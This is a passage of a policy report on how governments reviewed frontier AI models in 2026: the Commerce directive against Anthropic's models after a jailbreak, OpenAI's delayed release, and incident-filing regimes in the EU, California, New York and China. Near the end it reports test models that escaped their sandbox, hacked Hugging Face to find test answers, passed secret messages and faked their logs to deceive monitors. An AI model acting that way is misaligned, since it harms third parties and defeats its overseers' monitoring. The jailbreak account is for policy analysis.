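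The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and that public rules often follow. Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The other departments that review licence applications therefore did not have to sign off. Anthropic got phone calls, whereas an exporter whose licence BIS intends to refuse first gets written reasons and a chance to respond.

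Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is BIS's power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The American law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for finding such a risk. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

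Commerce also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. American law counts some disclosures to foreigners inside the country as exports, but only if they "release" technology or source code. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release. It compares access to a model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

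Commerce could reply that rivals copy models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about. That is a reason to limit bulk use, but hardly to stop a foreign employee from asking Fable to check a program. BIS's November rule on remote access to chips does not settle the matter, because it still depends on exporting a chip.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the next developer to receive such a letter will still not know whether it is lawful.

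### The government's reasons and the objections

David Sacks, an adviser to the President, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or remove the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote, according to the Miami Herald. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access. An administration official said that no other model had yet reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. The Post reported that the dispute over Mythos users had also alarmed the NSA, which was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch.

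Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that some less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tested wrote code demonstrating the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the models could check it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending software normally ask.

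More than 100 specialists in cybersecurity and technology policy also signed an open letter arguing that the models' value in finding and repairing flaws outweighed the risk that attackers would jailbreak Fable (Fortune, 2026). The directive had also blocked access to Mythos 5, although its users were selected partners doing defensive work.

Anthropic and the government may have been asking different questions. Anthropic asked how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do, and on the public evidence it added very little. Officials may have asked how long the safeguards would hold, given the model's abilities, if researchers could get past part of them within two days. Anthropic says it deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak only got through requests within that margin. A tester could check this by trying to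 extend the technique to a clearly dangerous task, though that would probably take more than an afternoon.

It is not clear whether any government tester tried this before the letter went out. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this function belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI, but he did not identify any test that CAISI had finished by 12 June.

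Even the sequence of warnings is in dispute. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call with no details of the threat. A dated log of each contact, which BIS should keep in any licensing case, would resolve much of the dispute.

On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concerns, who had tested the model, and whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice procedures that the 2018 law requires for controls on emerging technology. Commerce could answer most of these questions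 from a well-kept case file.

### The terms of return

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He wrote in a letter that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

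The version with fewer safeguards thus came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly concerned with who could use the model. It could approve the users of Mythos 5 by name, but it had to rely on safeguards to restrain whoever signed up for Fable 5.

During the talks, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement covers the old safeguards, it weakens the case for withdrawing the model. But this is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and it doesn't include the date or methods of the tests.

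Lutnick's final letter records three commitments by Anthropic, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Nobody can measure compliance with a promise to work on standards in the way that an engineer can check whether a data centre has exceeded a limit on computing power, as in the Johor example.

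Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. This would relieve some of the shortages at CAISSI, but it would also make the small testing centre more dependent on a company whose models it tests.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

In OpenAI's case, the government intervened before the model was public. Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. Axios's source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant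 parts of the government had tested and approved it, while sources cited by Tom's Hardware described a warning not to release it without approval.

OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company was complying for the short term but did not want this to become the normal procedure. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that the general release would be on 9 July.

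Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and a White House official who rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official's account fits the public legal record, which contains a request to OpenAI but no order. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival, Anthropic, lose its best models in a day. Kessler later told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the June order. It is reasonable to infer that the threat of similar action made OpenAI more willing to cooperate, though OpenAI had been showing officials the model since before the directive against Anthropic.

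The two cases differed in several well-documented ways. Anthropic received an order backed by penalties, whereas OpenAI received a request. Anthropic had to withdraw models already in use, including Fable 5, which was unavailable for 18 days. OpenAI delayed a general release by 13 days and kept its preview running throughout. The Anthropic case began with a report of a jailbreak, while the OpenAI case began with an assessment of what the model could do.

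The reasons for the difference are less certain. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Sacks had attacked it publicly, and Lutnick addressed his letters about the return of the models to its chief compute officer instead of Amodei. But the administration also restricted OpenAI's model, for the reason it had given in June, that models at Mythos's level needed special treatment. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-5.6 was close to that level. Its largest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark, although in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers it did not produce a complete working attack without help.

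Timing could explain much of the rest. Officials could ask OpenAI to wait because it had not yet released its model, but by 12 June Anthropic had already released its own. Another possible cause, neither technical nor partisan, is distrust over the list of Mythos users. The public evidence is not enough to tell how much each mattered.

### A framework without a public text

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the early August deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with invited companies but did not plan to publish it.

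Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on sources who attended or were briefed on those meetings. A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testers therefore examine something close to the public version, but the developer has less time to correct any faults they find.

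Various officials conduct the review instead of a single office. This brings in more expertise, but it may leave nobody responsible for the case file. Without a step like clearance in American merger cases, which assigns each investigation to one agency, a developer could answer the same question repeatedly and still not know whose objection would count.

The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering whether to include open models. Pre-release review matters most for such models, since a recall cannot undo downloads.

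Smaller developers had particular reason to complain. Fortune (2026) reported in August that neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners was public. A company outside the meetings therefore could not tell whether its next model might qualify. In September, sources told Axios that they still did not know how to engage the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered model. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) adds that the scheme had no public standard for reporting incidents.

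CBS News confirmed that month that the framework was still unpublished. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House cyber office later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

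The American reviews also affect allied governments. In September City AM, a London newspaper, reported a request that American agencies test new models before UK AISI does. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but testing after the Americans could leave it too little time to find problems. The Americans would then lose a second opinion from a better-funded testing centre. American officials could defend the request as a way to limit how many people handle a powerful unreleased model.

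Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, leads a task force that has 120 days to do its work. That work could clarify some of these matters if the government publishes it.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

CAISI used to publish some of its model assessments. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter on 30 June asking the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. The pause continued past the August deadline, and in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

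The halt may not be complete. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was released on 16 June, so the assessment must have come out at about the time of the halt or later. Officials may have meant the halt to cover only American models, or only models reviewed before release, but one assessment is too little evidence to tell.

Reviewers have good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. A developer that knew the questions in the NSA's benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold. Attackers can use the details of a jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Developers also need the kind of confidentiality exporters already have. The Congressional Research Service warns that a store of sensitive information about models could become a target.

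These reasons justify withholding test questions, attack details and trade secrets, but not the name of the office that handles applications. The government could also publish the kinds of ability that qualify a model as covered, the stages of a review and a short summary of the reasons for each decision. Britain's merger authority did something similar when it published its reasoning on Microsoft and Inflection. The case for secrecy also weakens with time. Anthropic described Amazon's jailbreak in outline once its new filter was ready, so a government summary at the same level of detail would have given attackers no new information.

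Because the decisions are secret, other developers do not know what kind of jailbreak would lead Commerce to withdraw a model, so they may delay harmless releases or overlook a fault that officials would consider serious. New reviewers cannot learn from past decisions either, unless the agencies keep a searchable internal archive. Even then, outsiders could not check whether the government treats similar models alike, which is the main question the Anthropic and OpenAI cases leave open.

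Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks that could serve some of the purposes of precedents. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. According to Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure. Officials would have had to dispute that score or explain why another measure mattered more. But the companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so CAISI would need enough expertise to set the scores itself.

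### Connecting the testers to the decision

CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, so the June dispute offers some evidence of what happens when one organisation has both technical testers and legal power. The department's legal power produced quick results. Within 18 days, Anthropic had built a new filter and promised the government more access, although it publicly rejected the reasons for the directive.

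But the public record doesn't show that the testers' findings guided the decision to use that power. The government had received notice of the launch and had helped test the safeguards, yet it changed its position three days after release, following calls from companies. CAISI's documented work concerns the safeguards and the return of the models. If CAISI did examine Amazon's report before the letter went out, Commerce could strengthen its case considerably by saying so.

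In the OpenAI case, CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its general release, while OpenAI's experts were available, which is roughly how a technical review should work. But there was no formal decision, so there were no published reasons and nothing to appeal. Companies could learn from the case that cooperation brings a release within about two weeks, but not which test results would have led to a refusal.

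Congress could let Commerce suspend a model for, say, three days in an emergency. The suspension would end automatically unless a tester had signed a technical finding and a lawyer had linked it to the statute. Officials could then act before they were certain, but they could not keep a model offline indefinitely without doing the analysis. Three days might be too short for a difficult case, so the law would need to allow an extension for stated reasons. CAISI would also need staff ready to start work at night and on weekends.

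The public does not know what CAISI found in GPT-5.6 or whether OpenAI changed anything because of it, and this information would be the most useful for judging the reviewers. If the testers found a serious weakness that OpenAI then repaired, the 13-day delay was well justified. If they found nothing, the delay may still have been reasonable, and the government would have learned that its testers could clear such a model within two weeks.

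## Filings with AI regulators in the EU, California, New York and China

In the American reviews of 2026, developers often did not know which office would handle a new model or what they had to send it. Laws in the EU, California, New York and China specify both, but the agencies that receive the filings have very different backgrounds. The European Commission created its AI Office for this work. California chose its disaster-response agency, New York chose its financial regulator, and China chose the agency that already policed online content.

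| Recipient | What the law sends it | Staff or money | Early record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Notifications of large models, safety documents, reports of serious incidents | 145 staff (July 2026) | Talks with developers, but apparently no public count of notifications |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | 2 posts and $618,000 proposed (March 2026) | Gave no number when asked in August 2026 |
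| New York's Department of Financial Services | The same, plus statements of ownership | About $9 million (spring 2026) | None, because the law starts in January 2027 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessments of public AI services | National and provincial offices | 302 services filed by the end of 2024 |

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU requires developers to notify the Commission when a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. In the notification, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission must accept or reject that argument, so even a routine filing can require a legal decision about what a model can do. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and it must publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk.

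The AI Office alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities check many AI products after they go on sale, but the developer of a frontier model deals with the AI Office rather than with regulators in 27 member states.

If informal talks fail and the Office demands documents, Article 91 of the Act requires it to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The developer risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading. Under Article 92, the Office may evaluate the model only if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

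A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation by sending the Office a "qualified alert", which must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission appointed 60 members to the panel for two-year terms starting in June 2026, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. An alert brings in expertise the Office may lack, but officials must still decide whether the alert justifies using their powers.

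### What competition cases lend the AI Office

The Commission has decided competition cases for more than 60 years, and the AI Act uses much of the same procedure. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The developer can then appeal to the EU's highest court, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had none of these protections before Lutnick's directive took its models offline in June.

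Article 93 also lets the Commission make a developer's promises legally binding, as it often does with companies it suspects of abusing a dominant position. Officials with competition experience know how to word a request for documents so that a judge will uphold it, and how to draft a commitment that someone can check later. Those skills matter as much to the AI Office as knowledge of AI, and developing them takes longer than building a test of a model's hacking ability.

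Competition practice is a poor guide to how quickly AI regulators need to work, though. Large antitrust cases take years, while a frontier model may be out of use within a year. A developer can usually keep selling its model during an investigation, so it loses little from a long case, unlike companies waiting to merge.

### Seventy-two people in two teams

Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, said only about 35 worked on enforcement. Her figure matches Soares's if she counted just the compliance team.

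Agence Europe counted slightly earlier, after the Mythos Preview release in April, and found 40 of 140 staff working on AI safety. The Office therefore seems to have gained about five people shortly before its powers began without adding safety staff, although the two counts may define safety work differently. Neither count shows how many of the safety staff can test a model themselves.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. If it gets them all and assigns them to these two teams, the teams will have 110 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, so the AI Office would still be at least 50 short. Its 110 people would handle both testing and enforcement, while UK AISI probably has about as many people and no enforcement duties.

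Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the EU AI Office could enforce them. The European Commission reports that it has since received information and held technical dialogues. No count of notifications appears to be public, nor does any formal case against a developer. This is only weak evidence that the Office has been inactive, because a dialogue may persuade a developer to fix a fault without any public record.

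Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign. An officer can compare a signatory's conduct with the code. For Meta, the officer must first work out what the Act's more general wording requires, so reviewing one non-signatory could take as much work as reviewing several signatories.

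Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement "to set the tone for years". Patent examiners' early habits persist, which somewhat supports this view and is a reason not to spend the whole first year on friendly dialogues. The AI Office at least has colleagues elsewhere in the Commission who regularly make formal decisions.

### California's two agencies

Under California's SB 53, filings go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the response to wildfires, earthquakes and cyberattacks. The Attorney General enforces the law and can sue a developer for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

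The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Developers post these documents on their own websites and can comply in full even if no official reads them.

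Cal OES receives two kinds of filing. One is the report of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must file within 15 days of discovering the incident, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The report can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

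Large developers must also send confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The usual interval is three months, but Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes a clause that lets the developer choose another "reasonable schedule". In New York's version, the regulator must agree to the change. Both laws cover only assessments the developer has made, so a company can reduce what it has to send by doing less assessment.

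The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and that Cal OES will publish its first summary report in 2027. Until then, outsiders can judge the system only from what officials choose to mention.

### Two posts for the filings, eight for enforcement

The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two posts and $618,000 for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Department of Justice would get eight posts and $2.2 million for SB 53. In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving both requests open, so the legislature may have approved different amounts.

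The agenda also shows that the analysis legislators saw before passing SB 53 omitted the cost to Cal OES because of late amendments. They assigned the filings to the agency without an estimate of the staff it would need to read them.

If five large developers each send a summary every three months, Cal OES will receive 20 a year, which two people could handle. Judging whether a summary has left out something important is harder, because it takes someone who knows how developers use unreleased models. Cal OES has looked outside the agency for that knowledge. *AI Science Advisor to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services* (2026), an April job notice from the non-profit California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), offered $190,000 to $220,000 for an adviser who would work in the agency for at least a year. The council would employ the adviser, so a senior source of technical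 advice at Cal OES might not be on its permanent staff.

The Attorney General pays less for some of the same knowledge. In spring 2026 his office advertised two roles relevant to SB 53, a technical adviser at $114,000 to $153,000 and a technology lawyer at $144,000 to $193,000. The lawyer would join a department with thousands of employees and long experience of taking companies to court, but the technical adviser would have few colleagues to learn from.

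*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI oversight programme in February. In January, his office had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexual images that its chatbot made of people without their consent. The case shows that the office can act quickly, but the harm was visible in the images. Lawyers would need technical evidence to do much with a claim that a developer had understated the risk of a biological attack.

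The same month, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently the first such allegation. OpenAI denied it, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors normally decline to comment in this way, but it leaves other developers without a ruling on what the law requires.

### What had reached the portal by August

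Cal OES set up a secure portal for reports. On 10 August 2026, a State Assembly committee asked whether the agency had received any. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the agency, said his staff were working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the law's threshold. He gave no number of reports, according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

The law had been in force for more than seven months by then. If all five developers had made assessments and kept the standard schedule, they would have had to submit about ten summaries of internal-use risk. Snow said that Cal OES "can receive" such summaries but did not say that it had received any. He also told the committee that his staff were still setting up standard operating procedures for reports of extreme AI incidents, and that after several incidents that summer they had briefed developers on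 their duties.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims. Besides discussing triage, the report says the choice of how detailed frameworks should be will shape the system for years. It also concludes that California needs stronger organisations for evaluating models and that the government needs enough information about serious incidents.

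So far, California's system relies much more on trust than on verification. An officer at Cal OES who receives a vague report can ask for more detail but has no general authority to write rules on what reports must contain. The lack of such rules will also make triage hard. Anyone can use the portal, so the officer may receive a complaint about a rude chatbot alongside a report of an escaped model, each described in a few sentences. The officer could sort reports by whether the danger is continuing and whether the sender has direct knowledge, but would often need a follow-up call to find out.

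The careers of people who worked on the Carnegie report show how small the pool of experts is. One author now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. For California, hiring one specialist would be a large addition to a team of two.

### New York's office inside a financial regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that gave it the same thresholds as SB 53 and require nearly the same published documents. But developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows, and a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS) will receive reports and oversee compliance.

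Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership changes. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

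These companies also share the office's running costs. In spring 2026 the office had a budget of about $9 million, close to what CAISSI receives without its loan, and was recruiting a deputy director at a salary of $172,787 to $213,995. Five developers splitting the budget equally would pay $1.8 million each. If one left, the other four would each pay $2.25 million, so the office would keep its budget. This makes its income steadier than if it charged per filing, but it gives developers a shared interest in keeping the office small.

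### What bank supervisors know

Since 2017, DFS has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so its staff already know how to log an incomplete first report and follow up on missing details. They also have useful experience checking who owns the companies they license and keeping examination findings confidential. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) expects the department to seek a leading role in AI, as it did in cybersecurity.

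Bank examiners return to the same institutions every year and follow up on the faults they found last time. That routine would suit frontier AI because the office will deal repeatedly with a handful of developers. An examiner could compare each quarterly summary with the previous one and ask why a risk had disappeared, which takes persistence and a good archive more than a doctorate in machine learning.

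The size of a risk is harder to judge for AI models than for banks. A bank examiner can sample loans, compare the losses with those at hundreds of other banks, and check whether the bank has enough capital to absorb them. There are no comparable records for estimating the chance that a model will help build a weapon. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has also struggled to act quickly in bank supervision. Its review of Signature Bank's 2023 failure found that DFS had too few examiners and needed clearer procedures for escalating problems they had identified.

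Experience with licensing will only partly transfer, because the disclosure statement is much weaker than a bank's licence. Neither law firm describes a power to refuse a complete statement because the model is dangerous, or to inspect a model as an examiner inspects a bank's books. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share of costs. A year of daily fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the first breach of other requirements and $3 million for later ones.

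The office's most useful power may be its authority to write rules, which lets it require further reports or publications. California would generally have to amend its law to do the same. But the federal government could challenge both laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls them prime targets of an executive order directing agencies to contest state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" standard. The risk of losing its powers in court will make it harder for the office to recruit people who have other offers.

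### One incident under three laws

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped their closed test environment by finding an unknown flaw in the software between it and the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to the test. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

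The table shows the deadlines that would have applied if OpenAI had understood what happened on 13 July, all three laws had been fully in force, and each had covered the incident. The EU deadline comes from the code of practice, which OpenAI signed. The Act itself requires a report "without undue delay".

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
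| Deadline | 18 July, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 28 July | 16 July |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Cal OES | The new office inside DFS |
| What the recipient can do | Demand documents, test the models, order restrictions and impose fines | Share the report with other officials; only the Attorney General can seek penalties | Share the report with other agencies, including the Attorney General, and write new reporting rules |

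On these assumptions, OpenAI's public statement would have come before California's deadline but after the other two. A first report within three days would probably have contained little information, since the company was still investigating. But it would have let officials ask early whether the models were still active and whether other companies were at risk.

OpenAI may not have had to report anything to California, though. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than a billion dollars of damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke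 it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That is strong evidence that they tried to deceive their monitors. The test was meant to provoke hacking, but not an attack on a real company. The main remaining doubt is whether the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. There is a good argument that it did, because the agents escaped, coordinated in secret and attacked an outsider.

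Cal OES took the opposite view before METR's findings came out. In his answer to the committee, Snow did not say which categories the agency had considered. The Assembly's background paper listed only death, injury and a billion dollars of damage as grounds for a report, and left out deception. The agency may have a careful legal analysis on file. If it doesn't, a colleague will find it hard to reopen the question in light of METR's findings.

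Bonta, whose office enforces the law, announced an investigation into the hack even though the agency that receives incident reports had judged it not reportable. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A lower threshold for harm would not catch every case. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, and one of its employees told the Assembly that a model below the frontier was involved. SB 53 would not require a report on such a model, whatever it did. Fuller reports would also help. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how soon OpenAI noticed, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. None of the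 four items in a California report directly covers these points.

The EU has a better chance of getting answers, at least on paper. The code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and the attack on Hugging Face probably was one. The unreleased model raises a legal problem, because the Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market. But OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on 9 July, so the Office could start with that model. Its powers to compel companies took effect on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. A group representing small European technology companies complained to Soares that Europe had responded to the incident with silence. The Office may have questioned OpenAI in private, but the public has not seen the result.

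### China's register of AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China has handled far more filings than the other three bodies. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file the service before offering it to the public. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The filing works much like a licence, because the company cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing.

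The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, including 238 added that year, or about 20 a month. The total had passed 600 by November 2025. Companies apply through their province's cyberspace office, which checks the documents and tests the service before passing the case to the national office. An app that only uses a model already on the register needs just a local registration. Provincial offices completed 105 of these in 2024.

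This triage is sensible because provincial staff deal with incomplete applications and simple apps, which leaves the national office more time for new models. An American or European office could copy the arrangement without copying the purpose of the review. It would need clear guidance to keep local decisions consistent, just as King County's food inspectors needed to compare notes.

A technical standard from February 2024 set out the tests. A company had to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, most of them political, discriminatory, commercial or related to people's rights. Staff then had to put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. In a separate test, the model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The limit on wrongful refusals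 is a good idea, because without it a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything.

Reviewers who are good at these tests may not be good at judging catastrophic risk. A content reviewer can usually tell whether an answer is acceptable by reading it. The reviewer needs a biologist to judge whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen, and often needs to know whether the same help is available elsewhere. To find out whether a model can hack a company, testers have to give it tools and time and let it try.

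The pass marks also suit less severe harms. If one chatbot answer in ten is politically unacceptable, the regulator can ask for corrections later, but a model that gave useful help with one biological weapon request in ten would be extremely dangerous. Random sampling can also miss rare failures. If a model behaved dangerously on one in 10,000 random questions, a test of 1,000 would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time.

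The rules also exempt models that a company uses internally or for research without offering them to the public. An incident like OpenAI's, which involved an unreleased model, could therefore begin outside the filing system. The Administration's register lists each service's name, company, province and filing date, so outsiders can count the approvals but cannot tell what the testers found. The Administration may well have specialists in cyber or biological risk, or be able to borrow them from other ministries, but the number of approvals is not evidence of either.

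## Using outside reviewers to supply missing capacity

California arranged for a non-profit to employ its AI science adviser. Three American proposals from 2026 would go much further by having outside organisations do most of the technical review of frontier models. The proposals differ in who chooses the reviewers and who pays them, and an experiment on pollution auditors in India suggests that both matter.

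### Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department

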